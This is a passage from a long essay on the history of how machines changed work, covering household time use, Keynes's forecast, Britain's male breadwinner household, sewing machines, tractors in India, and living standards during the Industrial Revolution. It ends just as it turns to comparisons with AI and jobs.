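Cowan did not think technology had failed women, because the heavy labour had mostly gone. She also credited vaccines and antibiotics with removing long spells of nursing, which time studies rarely covered. A child with measles might need a month of nursing, and a patient with pneumonia six months in bed. A mother who regularly had to do this nursing could not easily hold a full-time job.

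### Where the saved hours went

Cowan's figure of 50 to 60 hours and the fall from 58 to 18 reported by Greenwood and colleagues can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Daminger points out in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that the answer depends on what counts as housework. Cooking, dishwashing and laundry took much less time by the end of the century, but shopping, childcare and managing the household did not shrink in the same way. Cowan was describing full-time housewives, who became a smaller share of women. The 58 hours are the total for a whole household, which in 1900 might have included a grown daughter or a servant. In his model, Devereaux treats the same 58 hours as one woman's work, which is another reason to think his peasant women's hours are too high.

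Valerie Ramey made the most thorough estimates, in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). She compiled nearly every time-use study since 1912, most of them diaries in which people wrote down what they did each day. She used the broad definition of home production, which includes shopping and the care of children and elderly relatives. Women aged 18 to 64 spent about 18 fewer hours a week on home production in 2005 than in 1900, and men spent about 13 more, according to NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008).

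The timing suggests that appliances alone did not reduce women's work at home. Women's home production fell by only about 6 hours a week between 1900 and 1965, when most of the machines arrived. It fell by another 12 hours by 2005, mostly between 1965 and 1975, when many more married women were taking jobs. Appliances may have made it possible for women to do less at home, but most women did not do less until they had another use for the time.

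Ramey and Francis put market work and home production together. Market work here includes unpaid work on a family farm.

| Hours a week, ages 25 to 54 | 1900 | 1960 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women: market work | 7.9 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 26.1 |
| Women: home production | 50.4 | 42.4 | 32.5 | 31.1 |
| Women: total | 58.3 | 56.3 | 52.5 | 57.2 |
| Men: market work | 49.4 | 40.8 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
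| Men: home production | 3.7 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| Men: total | 53.1 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 54.1 |

Total working hours fell until about 1980 and then rose, and in 2005 people in the middle of life worked almost exactly as long as in 1900. Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* extends the series to 2023 and finds totals 3 or 4 hours a week lower than in the early 1900s.

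These figures depend on which activities count as leisure. Ramey and Francis used a 1985 survey in which people rated how much they enjoyed activities, from 0 to 10. Paid work scored 7, laundry 4.8 and reading or talking to children 8.6. Ramey and Francis counted most activities that scored below paid work as work, so changing a nappy is home production and playing with the baby is leisure. The early figures are rougher than the late ones because there are no time diaries for 1900 itself.

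Average time spent on home production across the whole population rose slightly during the twentieth century. Ramey (2010), in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, gives several reasons. Children, who do little housework, became a smaller share of the population, and retired people, who do a lot, became a larger one. Households also got smaller, and cooking for two takes nearly as long as cooking for four.

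Time spent on childcare rose as well, especially from the 1990s onwards among parents with degrees. Valerie and Garey Ramey think much of this extra time went on getting children into good universities, by tutoring them and driving them to activities. They tested this by looking at Canada, where universities differ less in prestige, and found no such increase among parents with degrees. If they are right, some of the hours that machines saved went into a competition in which one family's extra effort pushes others to match it.

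### Keynes's fifteen hours

In 1930 Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people would share out the little remaining work, at about fifteen hours a week each. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because the factory week had been getting shorter for a century and appliances were making housework lighter.

Paid hours per worker have fallen. An American worker now works about 43% fewer hours than in 1870, and a Swedish worker's year has gone from over 3,400 hours to about 1,600, according to figures cited by Economist Writing Every Day. These declines are the best evidence hopeful writers have, but the American week has shortened little since the middle of the twentieth century and is still far longer than fifteen hours.

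Accounts of American hours usually start from a factory week of nearly 60 hours in 1900, which also exaggerates the fall. Only a fifth of workers were in manufacturing then. Farm workers averaged 46 hours a week over the year, because the winters were slack. A man who moved from a farm to a factory in 1900 probably worked longer hours as a result.

Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week failed even though the economy grew enough to allow it. American output per hour of work rose eightfold in the twentieth century. If pay kept up, a man working 15 hours a week in 2000 could buy 2.4 times as much as a man working 50 hours a week in 1900. A man working 37 hours could buy almost six times as much.

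Economists describe the choice between income and free time with two opposing effects. When pay rises, people can afford more time off (the income effect), but each hour off costs them more in lost earnings (the substitution effect). Keynes's forecast assumes that the income effect is much stronger. Ramey finds that leisure responded so weakly to higher productivity that the two effects must roughly have cancelled out. She suggests that people may also have wanted more income because there were new things to buy, especially medical care that lengthens life. Employers may also have made work more pleasant, which would make people less eager for time off.

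Most employers offer a standard week, so workers rarely get to choose between 15 hours and 37. The hours people work are therefore only partly evidence of what they want. Even with a 15-hour week of paid work, the average American aged 25 to 54 would still have done about 24 hours of home production a week, at the 2005 level.

Working hours in the United States fell mainly among the young and the old, not evenly across the population as Keynes expected. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 worked 18 fewer hours a week in 2005 than in 1900, and spent 18 more on school. People over 65 gained about 14 hours of leisure a week, far more than any other age group. Partly because people lived longer, someone born in 1950 could expect almost 50% more leisure over a lifetime than someone born in 1890, though leisure took up about a quarter of both lives. Men over 65 did 34 hours of market work a week in 1900 and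 6 in 2005, and they are the only group of adult men whose average has fallen below fifteen hours.

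## How mechanisation changed men's and women's work

American women did more than three times as much market work in 2005 as in 1900, but in Britain many women first moved out of paid work after the machines arrived. Schneider writes that British women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. Erickson (2024), a Cambridge historian, thinks the record female employment of 2018 looks more like a return to an old pattern than a victory for equality.

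Comparisons over time also depend on whose work census takers counted. Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked, Often in the Formal Labor Force* (2026) puts the share of women in paid work around 1900 at 13.7% in Canada, 19.5% in the United States and 31.5% in Australia, and at more than a third in half of the rich countries with data. Counting unpaid work on family farms would raise the American figure a great deal. In *Liberation Technology?* (2026), a study of the sewing machine, Ager and Coluccia note that the 1860 census recorded about 15% of white women as employed. They also cite an estimate of 56% for all women, which includes those who probably worked in a family business. A farmer's daughter who left the dairy for a cotton mill would have looked like a new worker in the census, although she had worked for years.

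### Why British wives left paid work

In a male breadwinner household, the family lives on a man's wage while the woman does unpaid work at home. Historians agree that this became the usual arrangement among British workers during the nineteenth century, but they disagree about why.

Humphries and Schneider argue that the loss of hand spinning did much to make families dependent on the man's wage, because the woman's had disappeared. They write that this arrangement was "forced on men and women, not chosen by them".

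Other scholars think that wives left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure once their husbands earned more. In Jan de Vries's more elaborate version, families wanted more comfort and better care at home as they grew richer, but they could not yet buy acceptable substitutes for what a wife could provide, so her time became more valuable in the house than in the mill. Saito applies this explanation to several countries in *Historical Origins of the Male Breadwinner Household Model*.

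A wife who earned 5 shillings a week in a mill but paid 3 shillings for a child-minder and ready-made food would add 2 shillings to the family's income. A family living on the husband's 10 shillings a week would badly want the extra money, while a family living on 25 might prefer to have her at home. If the nearest mill were forty miles away, she could not take the job, whatever the family preferred.

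If wives chose to leave paid work, most should have left after men's pay rose, and the wives of well-paid men should have stayed at home wherever they lived. If the jobs vanished, women should have stopped earning before men's pay rose, and wives with similar husbands should have worked in some places and not in others.

The timing supports Humphries and Schneider, at least for the early decades. Household spinning disappeared before men's earnings rose much, and the parishes that answered the Poor Law Commissioners in the 1830s reported too little work for the women who wanted it.

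The evidence from family budgets is more mixed. In *The Origins and Expansion of the Male Breadwinner Family*, Horrell and Humphries collected the budgets of 1,350 working-class couples from 1787 to 1865 and calculated the husband's share of family income in households where he had work.

| Period | Husband's share of family income | His earnings after inflation (1791–95 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1791–95 | 73% | 100 |
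| 1796–1800 | 68% | 87 |
| 1816–20 | 66% | 80 |
| 1831–35 | 55% | 89 |
| 1836–40 | 64% | 117 |
| 1841–45 | 73% | 113 |
| 1846–50 | 83% | 138 |
| 1860–65 | 81% | 133 |

From the 1830s, husbands' earnings and their share of the family's income rose together, as one would expect if wives and children stopped working when they could afford to. Husbands' share also rose because poor relief and the food families produced for themselves declined.

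In 1787–90 factory workers earned about 74% more than farm labourers in the low-wage counties, yet they brought in only 53% of their families' income, compared with 74% for the labourers. The factory worker's wife and children could work at the mill too. The sample contains only 78 factory families, but it is hard to see why the poorer households, rather than the better-paid ones, would have chosen to give up a second income.

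The budgets also show that many families depended mainly on a man's earnings before the factories came. In farming families, wives earned at most 5% of the income in high-wage counties and 12% in low-wage ones, and children usually brought in more than their mothers. The earliest budgets date from 1787, when machines had already taken over much of the cotton spinning, so wives may have earned more before then. Even so, the loss of spinning probably did more to strengthen the male breadwinner household than to create it.

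The 1881 census allows a closer comparison, because some coal miners lived in the cotton districts and others in places with little except mines. Miners earned relatively well, and their households needed a lot of domestic work, so their wives had good reasons to stay at home.

| Miners' wives with regular paid work, 1881 | Cotton districts | Mining districts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45, no children at home | 73% | 7% |
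| Children at home, none of them working | 48% | 3% |
| Children at home, at least half of them working | 31% | 3% |

The wives in both columns had husbands in the same trade and children at the same stage, but those in the cotton towns were more than nine times as likely to have a regular job. Some couples may have moved to a cotton town because they both wanted to work, which would exaggerate the difference. The census also left out casual work. But a gap this large means that most wives in the mining districts had no real choice about whether to take a regular job.

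The cotton column gives some support to de Vries. Where wives could get work, fewer of them worked once their children were earning. But some of those not working were older, and may have left the mill when their first child was born and never gone back.

De Vries's explanation fits the second half of the nineteenth century better than the first. According to the summary of *The Breadwinner–Homemaker Household* (de Vries 2012), writers in France, England and Germany were still complaining around 1850, when a spinner who had lost her work in 1800 would have been old or dead, that working-class families with several earners were falling apart.

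Historians have also blamed trade unions that excluded women, laws that limited women's hours, and men's demands for a wage large enough to keep a family. Horrell and Humphries think these pressures added to the economic ones and mattered mainly by the middle of the century.

The arrangement in which husbands earned and wives kept house outlasted its causes. Humphries and Schneider accept that it spared many wives from doing housework after a day's paid work, but it left them dependent on their husbands, and families could become destitute if the man fell ill or earned too little. When married women returned to paid work after the Second World War, they still did most of the housework. Breaks in women's careers are still the largest cause of the gap between men's and women's pay in Britain.

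### The mill girls of New England

In the American Northeast, the first factories gave many young women paid work. Ager and Coluccia cite research by the economic historians Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff, who found that women and children produced much less than men on the region's grain, hay and dairy farms. A family therefore lost little when a daughter left, and mill owners could attract her with a modest wage. By 1832 nearly a third of the region's manufacturing workers were women.

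Postrel cites these women as an example of machines bringing freedom. They could take the work more easily than English spinners could, because a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, could hire a single daughter and put her in a boarding house while the rest of the family stayed on the farm.

Most of these women left the mills when they married, so they were independent for only a few years. The mills also took work away from other women. Farm families in New England had woven cloth, braided palm-leaf hats and bound shoes at home for merchants, much as English families had spun. This work was an important source of income for wives, widows and daughters. When the power loom and later the sewing machine moved it into factories, employers mostly hired young single women. Older widows with farmhouses to keep could not easily move to boarding houses in mill towns such as Lowell.

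### The sewing machine in Massachusetts

In 1860 the magazine Godey's Lady's Book, quoted by Conversable Economist, estimated that a man's shirt needed 20,620 stitches and so took about 14 hours to sew by hand.

At about the same time, Oliver Winchester, a shirt manufacturer in New Haven, Connecticut, reported how the sewing machine had changed paid sewing. His factory made 9,600 shirts a week, which would have taken 2,000 hand sewers at $3 a week each, but with machines 400 women did the work at $4 each. The labour cost of a shirt fell from about 62 cents to 17, and the savings covered the price of the machines within 14 weeks. Each operator earned a third more than a hand sewer, but the factory would have had to sell five times as many shirts to employ 2,000 women.

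Ager and Coluccia studied how the sewing machine affected women in Massachusetts. The state was a centre of the shoe and clothing trades, and families there also bought sewing machines for the home. To separate the two uses, they measured factory exposure by the share of each town's workers in 1860 who were in industries that later adopted the machine. For homes, they used old business directories to find when the first sewing-machine shop opened in each town. About a third of the 302 towns had a shop open.

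They then compared how women's lives changed in towns with more and less of each kind of exposure. If shoe towns and farming towns changed in the same way before 1860 but differently afterwards, the machine is a likely cause. They found few signs of earlier differences, except that shops tended to open in towns that were growing. To separate the machine's effect from town growth, they also compared industries within the same town, and found that women's employment grew in the industries that used the machine while men's did not.

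Demand for cheap clothes and shoes grew enough that the number of women working in those industries rose from about 3,100 in 1860 to 20,600 in 1900. Some women still lost work to factory machines, since fewer women worked in dressmaking shops in the towns where factories used these machines most.

The effect on women's paid work overall was smaller. In towns with more of the industries that used the machine, the share of women with any paid job rose only slightly, and by 1900 the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance. The opening of a shop had a clearer effect, which suggests that both factory jobs and the time women saved at home mattered.

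Town-wide averages can hide opposite changes among rich and poor, so Ager and Coluccia followed about 100,000 women from one census to the next, using family trees to trace those who had changed their surname on marriage. They grouped the women by household wealth in 1860 and looked at those who were still girls when the machine arrived.

| | Machines in local factories | Machines on sale for the home |
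|---|---|---|
| Women from poorer households | More paid work, fewer marriages, fewer children | More paid work, no clear change in number of children |
| Women from wealthier households | Almost no change | Less paid work, more marriages, more children |

A girl from a poor family could earn money in a shoe or clothing factory. Most women stopped working when they married, so she had more to lose by marrying early. By 1900 the differences in marriage and children were smaller, so some of these women had only put off having a family.

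A girl from a richer family saved hours of needlework too, but she had few acceptable ways to spend them on paid work. Respectable people looked down on women who worked outside the home, and teaching was almost the only white-collar job open to women. Ager and Coluccia think she married sooner and had more children instead. Women's clubs, which promoted reading, charity and civic reform, were also more common in towns with a sewing-machine shop and many affluent women, but the researchers don't claim that the machine caused them.

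The main results leave out households that reported no wealth, because the researchers couldn't tell whether these households were poor or had left the answer blank. The "poorer" women may therefore not include the poorest. A family in a town with a shop also may not have bought a machine, which cost $75 in 1859, when the average household income was about $500. A family that did buy one could also use it to earn money. *‘The Queen of Inventions’* (Arenas-Arroyo, 2025) studies how the home machine affected women's paid work and their children's prospects.

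### The plough

Farm tools shaped how men and women divided work long before sewing machines did. The Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that the plough had kept women out of the fields. Ploughing needs upper-body strength and is hard to do while watching small children, so men did it and women worked in or near the house. Where people farmed with a hoe, women did much more of the field work.

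Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether this division of labour still affects attitudes. They found that people descended from societies that used the plough hold less equal views about men and women today. Women from those societies are also less likely to have a job, run a business or take part in politics.

The causation could also run the other way, if societies that already wanted women at home were keener to adopt the plough. The researchers therefore used soil and climate to predict where people would adopt it. Wheat and barley benefit much more from ploughing than millet and sorghum do, so a region suited to wheat had a reason to adopt the plough unrelated to its views about women. The results held in this test and among children of immigrants who had grown up in the same country, which suggests that families pass these attitudes on long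 after they stop using the plough. A region that suits wheat may differ in other ways too, for example by supporting larger states, so the method reduces the doubt about causation but doesn't remove it.

The plough explains only 6% of the variation between countries in women's employment and 11% of the variation in how many firms have women among their owners, according to a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024).

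Attitudes inherited from plough farming don't explain the British case well on their own. By 1770, English farmers had used ploughs for centuries, yet hundreds of thousands of women still earned money by spinning. Old attitudes may have determined which paid work counted as women's, and may have made the loss of spinning work easier to accept, but they can't explain why women lost that work when they did.

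### Tractors and weeding in India

Indian farmers had about 2 million tractors in 1999 and about three times as many in 2011. *Gendering Technological Change* (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2020) studied how this affected men's and women's work. Like Caprettini and Voth's study of threshing machines, it used differences in soil to estimate the effect of mechanisation. Tractor-drawn equipment tills deeply, which suits loam better than clay, so districts with more loam adopted it faster for reasons unrelated to the local labour market.

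Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan found that mechanised tilling reduced women's work on farms much more than men's, although men did nearly all of the tilling. Their slides on the research (2024) report that women did 10% of the labour in tilling, 33% in sowing, 38% in weeding and 30% in harvesting. Deep tilling buries weeds, so a tractor that replaced a man and his bullocks in June also removed weeding work later in the season.

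Men did most of the weeding and lost some of that work too, but weeding was a larger share of women's work, and men were more likely to drive the tractors. In the later version of the study, a 10% rise in mechanised tilling reduced women's farm labour by 5%, and the women did not find more work outside farming. In the 2020 version, the estimated total loss between 1999 and 2011 was more than 22% of women's farm labour.

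Saha, Gulati and Bird, in *Agricultural Mechanization and Gendered Structural Transformation in India*, describe the same split, in which men moved into the reorganised farm work or other jobs and fewer rural women worked at all. The share of Indian women in the labour force fell from 47% to 26% around this time, probably a larger fall than tractors alone could explain.

A displaced woman in an Indian village was thus in much the same position as a labourer's wife in Suffolk in 1800. She did not run the new machine and had little other paid work within reach. The same was true of the rice transplanters in Telangana.

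### Who ran the machine, and who could leave

Machines that make work lighter sometimes shift it from men to women and children. Afridi and colleagues cite a 1980s study in which mechanical threshers had this effect, and English farmers had earlier used their threshing machines in the same way. In English cotton mills, however, mostly men operated the spinning mules.

Employers' decisions about whom to hire could also matter more than the machine. Ager and Coluccia cite research on typewriters, which spread through American offices from the 1880s. Employers gave the new typing and secretarial jobs to women, more women took paid work, and marriages and births fell. Vipond found that machines displaced the women in the English boot trade, where most men already at work kept their jobs.

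Japan shows that work can shift from women to men across a whole economy without any machine that favours men. According to Saito, married women did much of the productive work on Japan's farms and in its family businesses until the mid-1950s. Then manufacturing grew very quickly, families moved to the cities, and large companies hired mostly men for long careers. The women's jobs had not been specifically automated, but they left their work behind on the farm, and the number of full-time housewives rose until the end of the 1970s.

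Norwegian milkmaids fared better, but only in the long run. Milking by hand was almost entirely women's work, and girls in dairy districts often did it between the ages of 16 and 25. When farms bought milking machines after the Second World War, many of these young women moved to towns, stayed in education longer and found other jobs.

The American Economic Association summarises how incomes changed for Norwegians who turned 16 in 1970. For each additional milking machine per farm in their home district, young women ranked 4 to 13 percentiles lower in the national income distribution during the first five years. They began to overtake women from other districts after about fifteen years, and were ahead of them after 20 to 25. These women were young enough to train for other work, and schools and office jobs were open to them. The figures do not cover older milkmaids, such as those who were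 already fifty in 1970.

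## Whether life got better

The young Norwegian milkmaids eventually earned more than women from other districts, but a higher income doesn't prove their lives were better. In industrial Britain, wages, health and the quality of work changed in different directions and at different times. According to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, the debate over living standards intensified during the Cold War, when pessimists wanted to show that capitalism had made working people worse off and optimists wanted to defend it. Both sides have argued mostly about wages.

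### Engels' pause

Engels' pause is the period of British industrialisation, roughly 1790 to 1840, when output per head grew but real wages barely rose. It is named after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that factory owners were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

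Allen thinks the new technology caused both halves of this pattern. It increased the demand for capital, and the return on capital rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. In his account, people saved out of profits and rents, not wages, so high profits paid for more mills and machines. Owners had built enough of them by about the middle of the century, and after that wages rose with output.

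He built a model of the economy along these lines. It reproduced the pause without including bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars or the Corn Laws (tariffs that kept grain prices high until 1846), and he asked whether such events "really were just incidental". But the model's fit doesn't rule them out, because they could also have held wages down.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer data. He found that even by Allen's method output per worker had risen by 39%, not 46%, but his larger objection concerned prices.

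A real wage is a money wage divided by a price index. The index can sensibly be either a cost-of-living index, which covers what workers buy, or the GDP deflator, which covers what the country produces. Suppose a mill worker earns 120 pence a week and cloth sells for 12 pence a yard, so her wage is worth 10 yards. If cloth falls to 6 pence while her wage and the price of bread stay the same, her employer is now paying her the value of 20 yards. But if she spends nearly everything on bread and rent, she is hardly better off.

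The choice of wage data matters too. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) uses payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day-labourer worked. Gregory Clark's wage series rises faster still. The table compares the results for the same sixty years.

| Measure | Rise, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker (Allen) | 46% |
| Output per worker (Crafts) | 38% |
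| Real wage, standard cost-of-living index | 12% |
| Same money wages, Allen's own cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Same money wages, GDP deflator (Crafts) | 44% |
| Real wage (Humphries and Weisdorf) | 35% |
| Real wage (Clark) | 47% |

Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher ones. Humphries and Weisdorf's figure may also partly reflect people working more days, which raises yearly income.

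If wages kept up with the value of what workers produced, employers as a group did not take a growing share of it. Crafts puts labour's share of national income at 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, while Allen has it falling to 44%. The share going to profits rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but Crafts finds that this came at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. He still agrees that workers could buy little more than before. By 1840 their wages bought 27% more than in 1770, while output per worker had risen by 44%.

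Crafts thinks even the 12% rise in wages between 1770 and 1820 was a good result, because the population was growing so fast. The old economy could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. The population actually grew by 1.13% a year, so by 1820 there were about 35% more people than the slower rate would have produced. By his estimate, each extra 1% of people had once cut wages by about 0.7%, so wages should have fallen by about a quarter.

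### War and the price of bread

The Economist uses Crafts's figures to argue that machines were not to blame for the pause. It says employers paid fairly, and workers struggled because wars and grain tariffs made food expensive. Its main evidence is the gap between the two kinds of real wage. But Crafts also points to the falling price of exports such as cotton cloth, which widens the gap even if the price of bread never changes. The gap therefore can't measure how much of the hardship tariffs caused.

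The timing gives the tariff argument some support. On Crafts's figures, the amount that wages could buy rose by only 2% in the 1820s, when the wars were over but the Corn Laws were still in force. It rose by 17% in the 1840s, when Parliament repealed them. But it also rose by 11% in the 1830s, before the repeal. Tariffs probably made the pause worse but are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Writers on AI often cite Allen's version as a warning, as Frey does in *The Technology Trap*. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, sets it beside the hopeful long-run record. Crafts objects that the Industrial Revolution "is not a template" for a technology that raises productivity quickly while labour's share falls for decades, because productivity grew too slowly then. He estimates that steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and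 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent.

This warning, which The Economist quotes to reassure its readers, is only partly reassuring. If Britain had no fast-moving technology in those years, we can't infer from them that such technology would be harmless. Crafts also calls the effect on some workers "devastating", and gives the handloom weavers as his main example.

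### Health, height and child labour

English life expectancy at birth rose by five years between 1760 and 1800 and then hardly changed until 1850, according to Gallardo Albarrán's *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (2022). By the wage figures he uses, health improved while real wages were falling and stopped improving at about the time wages began to rise.

The growth of towns is one likely reason. In 1842 the sanitary reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. These averages are not life expectancies, and they exaggerate how much more dangerous Manchester was. Many of the dead were infants, and infants made up a larger share of the population in a fast-growing town full of young families.

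National life expectancy can also stagnate or fall because people move to places where lives are shorter. Suppose people live to 42 on average in the country and to 30 in the towns. If the towns' share of the population rises from 20% to 40%, the national average falls from 39.6 years to 37.2, although neither place has become deadlier.

Adult height gives another measure of health, because children who eat badly, work hard or are often ill tend to grow less. In 2008 the economist Francesco Cinnirella revised earlier estimates for Britain and found that nutrition, as judged from heights, declined throughout 1740–1865, apart from a partial recovery among people born between 1805 and 1814. He suggested that enclosure and the decline of cottage industry could partly explain the fall. This fits the spinners' experience, since a family that lost its winter earnings had less to spend on food.

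Machines can't explain all of the decline in Englishmen's heights, which skeletons suggest began around 1650, long before the first cotton mill. Most explanations for falling heights concern food, the intensity of work and unhealthy living conditions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015).

Many of the height measurements come from army volunteers, who were not a random sample. Suppose half of a country's young men are 165 centimetres tall and half are 171. In a bad year the army recruits equal numbers of each, and its recruits average 168. In a good year the taller men find better jobs and make up only a quarter of the recruits, so the average drops to 166.5 even though the population's heights have not changed. The height gap between rich and poor is harder to dismiss. Among those born in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth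 centuries, teenage boys whom a London charity sent to sea were 10 to 22 centimetres shorter than cadets at Sandhurst, the officers' academy.

Children had worked before there were factories, and girls had always spun, but the mills made their work longer and more dangerous. On the spinning mules, children called piecers joined broken threads and cleaned the machinery. In *Good Jobs and Bad Jobs in History* (2023), Schneider estimates that they worked about 69 hours a week. Some reported walking up to 20 miles a day beside the machine, though a lower estimate was 10. Mule spinners and overseers beat them with leather straps, most often towards the end of the day, when the children slowed down. A child from Huddersfield said the others would have fallen asleep without the beatings. The mule's returning carriage crushed some children as they cleaned it.

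Much of this testimony comes from parliamentary inquiries into limiting factory hours, and witnesses who wanted limits had a reason to describe the worst mills. But the mills' own records support their account of the hours, showing days of 12 hours or more, six days a week. The records also show why a poor family might send a child to work there. In 1790 a young piecer earned about 8 pence a day, more than twice what a grown woman earned at the spinning wheel.

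*Optimism or pessimism?* (Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong, 2021) combines wages, life expectancy, working hours and inequality into a single index of welfare. The index fell by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, because longer hours and rising inequality outweighed the gain in health. Between 1800 and 1850 it rose by about 0.7% a year, driven by rising wages. Over the whole ninety years it rose by about a quarter, a fifth less than one would expect from the growth of GDP per head.

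When welfare improved depends on the wage series. The index uses real wages that fell by almost 0.3% a year before 1800, but in Allen's series they rose by 0.39% a year over the same period and then did not rise again until 1830. With Allen's wages and everything else unchanged, welfare would have risen before 1800, stagnated for thirty years and improved only from the 1830s.

### Work at home and in the mill

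The index includes hours of work but not what those hours were like. Schneider has tried to fill this gap by scoring spinning jobs on the features workers cared about, which he inferred from strikes, reasons for quitting and similar evidence. The table gives his scores for 1790 on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Job | Pay per day | Hours a week | Control over the work | Safety from accidents | Safety from disease | Variety |
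|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinner | 3.5 pence | 48 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Jenny spinner, mostly at home | 17 pence | 48 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Water-frame worker | 8.7 pence | 69 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mule spinner | 44 pence | 66 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Young piecer | 8 pence | 69 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A woman who moved from the wheel to a water frame earned about 2.4 times as much a week. Per hour she earned about two-thirds more, if Schneider is right that hand spinners worked 48 hours a week, for which he has no direct evidence. But she gave up nearly all control over her day and breathed cotton dust, which could cause lasting lung disease. Doctors did not understand that disease well until much later, so she couldn't have weighed it against the pay. Estimates for Stockport and Manchester in the 1830s and 1840s suggest that 1 to 2.5% of workers a year were injured badly enough to need medical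 attention. At those rates, a worker's chance of such an injury over twenty years was between about one in five and two in five.

Jenny spinners briefly had both good pay and control over their hours, but factory competition soon ended this. In the mills, the mule spinner, usually a man, earned five times as much as the water-frame worker and set the pace of his own machine. Schneider doesn't add the scores into a total, and any total would depend on how much a woman who was short of food valued an hour of freedom.

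Schneider (2025), in *Meaningful Work in Historical Perspective*, approaches the same question using self-determination theory from psychology. The theory holds that people need to feel that they direct their own actions (autonomy), master challenges (competence) and are connected to others (relatedness). Since he can't interview the workers, he looks for evidence of whether they could take breaks, choose their methods, learn anything new or help one another.

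The clearest loss was autonomy. A home worker could stop to feed a child, but in the mill a bell fixed the hours, the machine set the pace, and owners fined people for lateness, swearing and, at the Strutt family's mills, "calling through the window to people in the street". This loss mattered most to E. P. Thompson.

The difference in competence is smaller. Schneider warns that it is easy to exaggerate what women lost, because hand spinning repeated the same few motions all day. He gives it the same low score for variety as minding a water frame. A hand spinner could at least try to make finer yarn, while in a factory the manager set the quality. Some mill workers reported pride in what they had learned. They also had workmates, and later trade unions, though many unions kept women out.

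Low pay may have spoiled some of the pleasures of working at home. Schneider notes that people find less meaning in work when it doesn't cover their basic needs. A full-time hand spinner in 1790 earned slightly less than he estimates one woman needed for a modest but respectable life, so she could seldom afford to use her freedom to stop when she chose.

No representative survey recorded these women's wellbeing, because such surveys began only in the second half of the twentieth century. Historians rely instead on letters, memoirs and official inquiries, which over-represent people who could write or whom investigators chose to question. Behaviour is an imperfect guide too. Many factory workers quit, which suggests to Schneider that the higher pay may not have made up for the conditions, but some may have left only to find a better mill. Hand spinners who went into the mills had often lost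 their old work already, so their move doesn't show that they preferred the factory.

### Cheap cloth and cheap food

Everyone who bought clothes could gain from the machines, including people who had lost work to them. Cotton yarn was far cheaper by the 1820s, but poor families spent much more on food than on clothes. If a family spends a tenth of its income on clothes and half on bread, halving the price of clothes saves it 5% of its income, and a 10% rise in the price of bread cancels that saving.

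Foreign customers also received much of the benefit. Britain exported a great deal of its cotton cloth, and as the price fell, each shipment paid for fewer imports. According to figures Crafts cites, Britain had to export about 1.8 times as much in 1840 as in 1801 to buy the same quantity of foreign goods.

In *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case?* (1988), Joel Mokyr measured how consumption of certain key goods was related to living standards between 1855 and 1900, then used that relationship to estimate living standards in 1790–1850 from consumption in those years. He could not reject the possibility that there had been little or no improvement. The method assumes that people's tastes were similar in both periods, and it can't prove that nothing improved, but a large rise in living standards should have shown up in his estimates.

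Food became cheap later, partly because of American farms. Allen cites research showing that imports of American grain after 1870 lowered the price of wheat in Britain and raised real wages. English labourers who grew wheat had to compete with those imports, which could threaten a ploughman's job in Suffolk even as they made bread cheaper for a mill worker in Bolton.

### Who gained, and when

Owners of mills and machines gained first. Some families moved up into the lower middle class, which grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Workers' share of families stayed at about 61%. Weavers gained for a generation and then lost more than they had gained. For most other workers, substantial gains came only after about 1840.

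A Suffolk woman born in 1760 might have started spinning at ten. On Schneider's figures, full-time spinning in 1770 paid a grown woman 13% more than she needed to keep herself. By 1800 it paid 18% less than she needed, if she could get the work, and by 1830, when this woman was seventy, it paid less than half. Her children, born around 1785, would have spent most of their working lives in years when real wages hardly moved, and the spinning that had brought money into her house was gone before they were old. A grandson born in 1815 would have been 25 when wages began to rise. On Allen's figures, they rose by about half over the next 35 years, and in his last working years he could have bought bread made from American wheat.

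## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Whether a bookkeeper or a translator in 2026 can learn anything from that family's history depends on how closely AI resembles the spinning mule and the tractor. Many economists used to assume the resemblance was close, and answered predictions of mass job losses by pointing to earlier technological revolutions. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026) reports that they have since become less dismissive of such predictions.

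The Chicago economist Erik Hurst asks four questions about any new machine, according to Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*. Does it complement workers or replace them? If it replaces them, can they use their skills elsewhere? What keeps them from moving into growing industries? How fast does the machine spread?

### How fast AI is spreading

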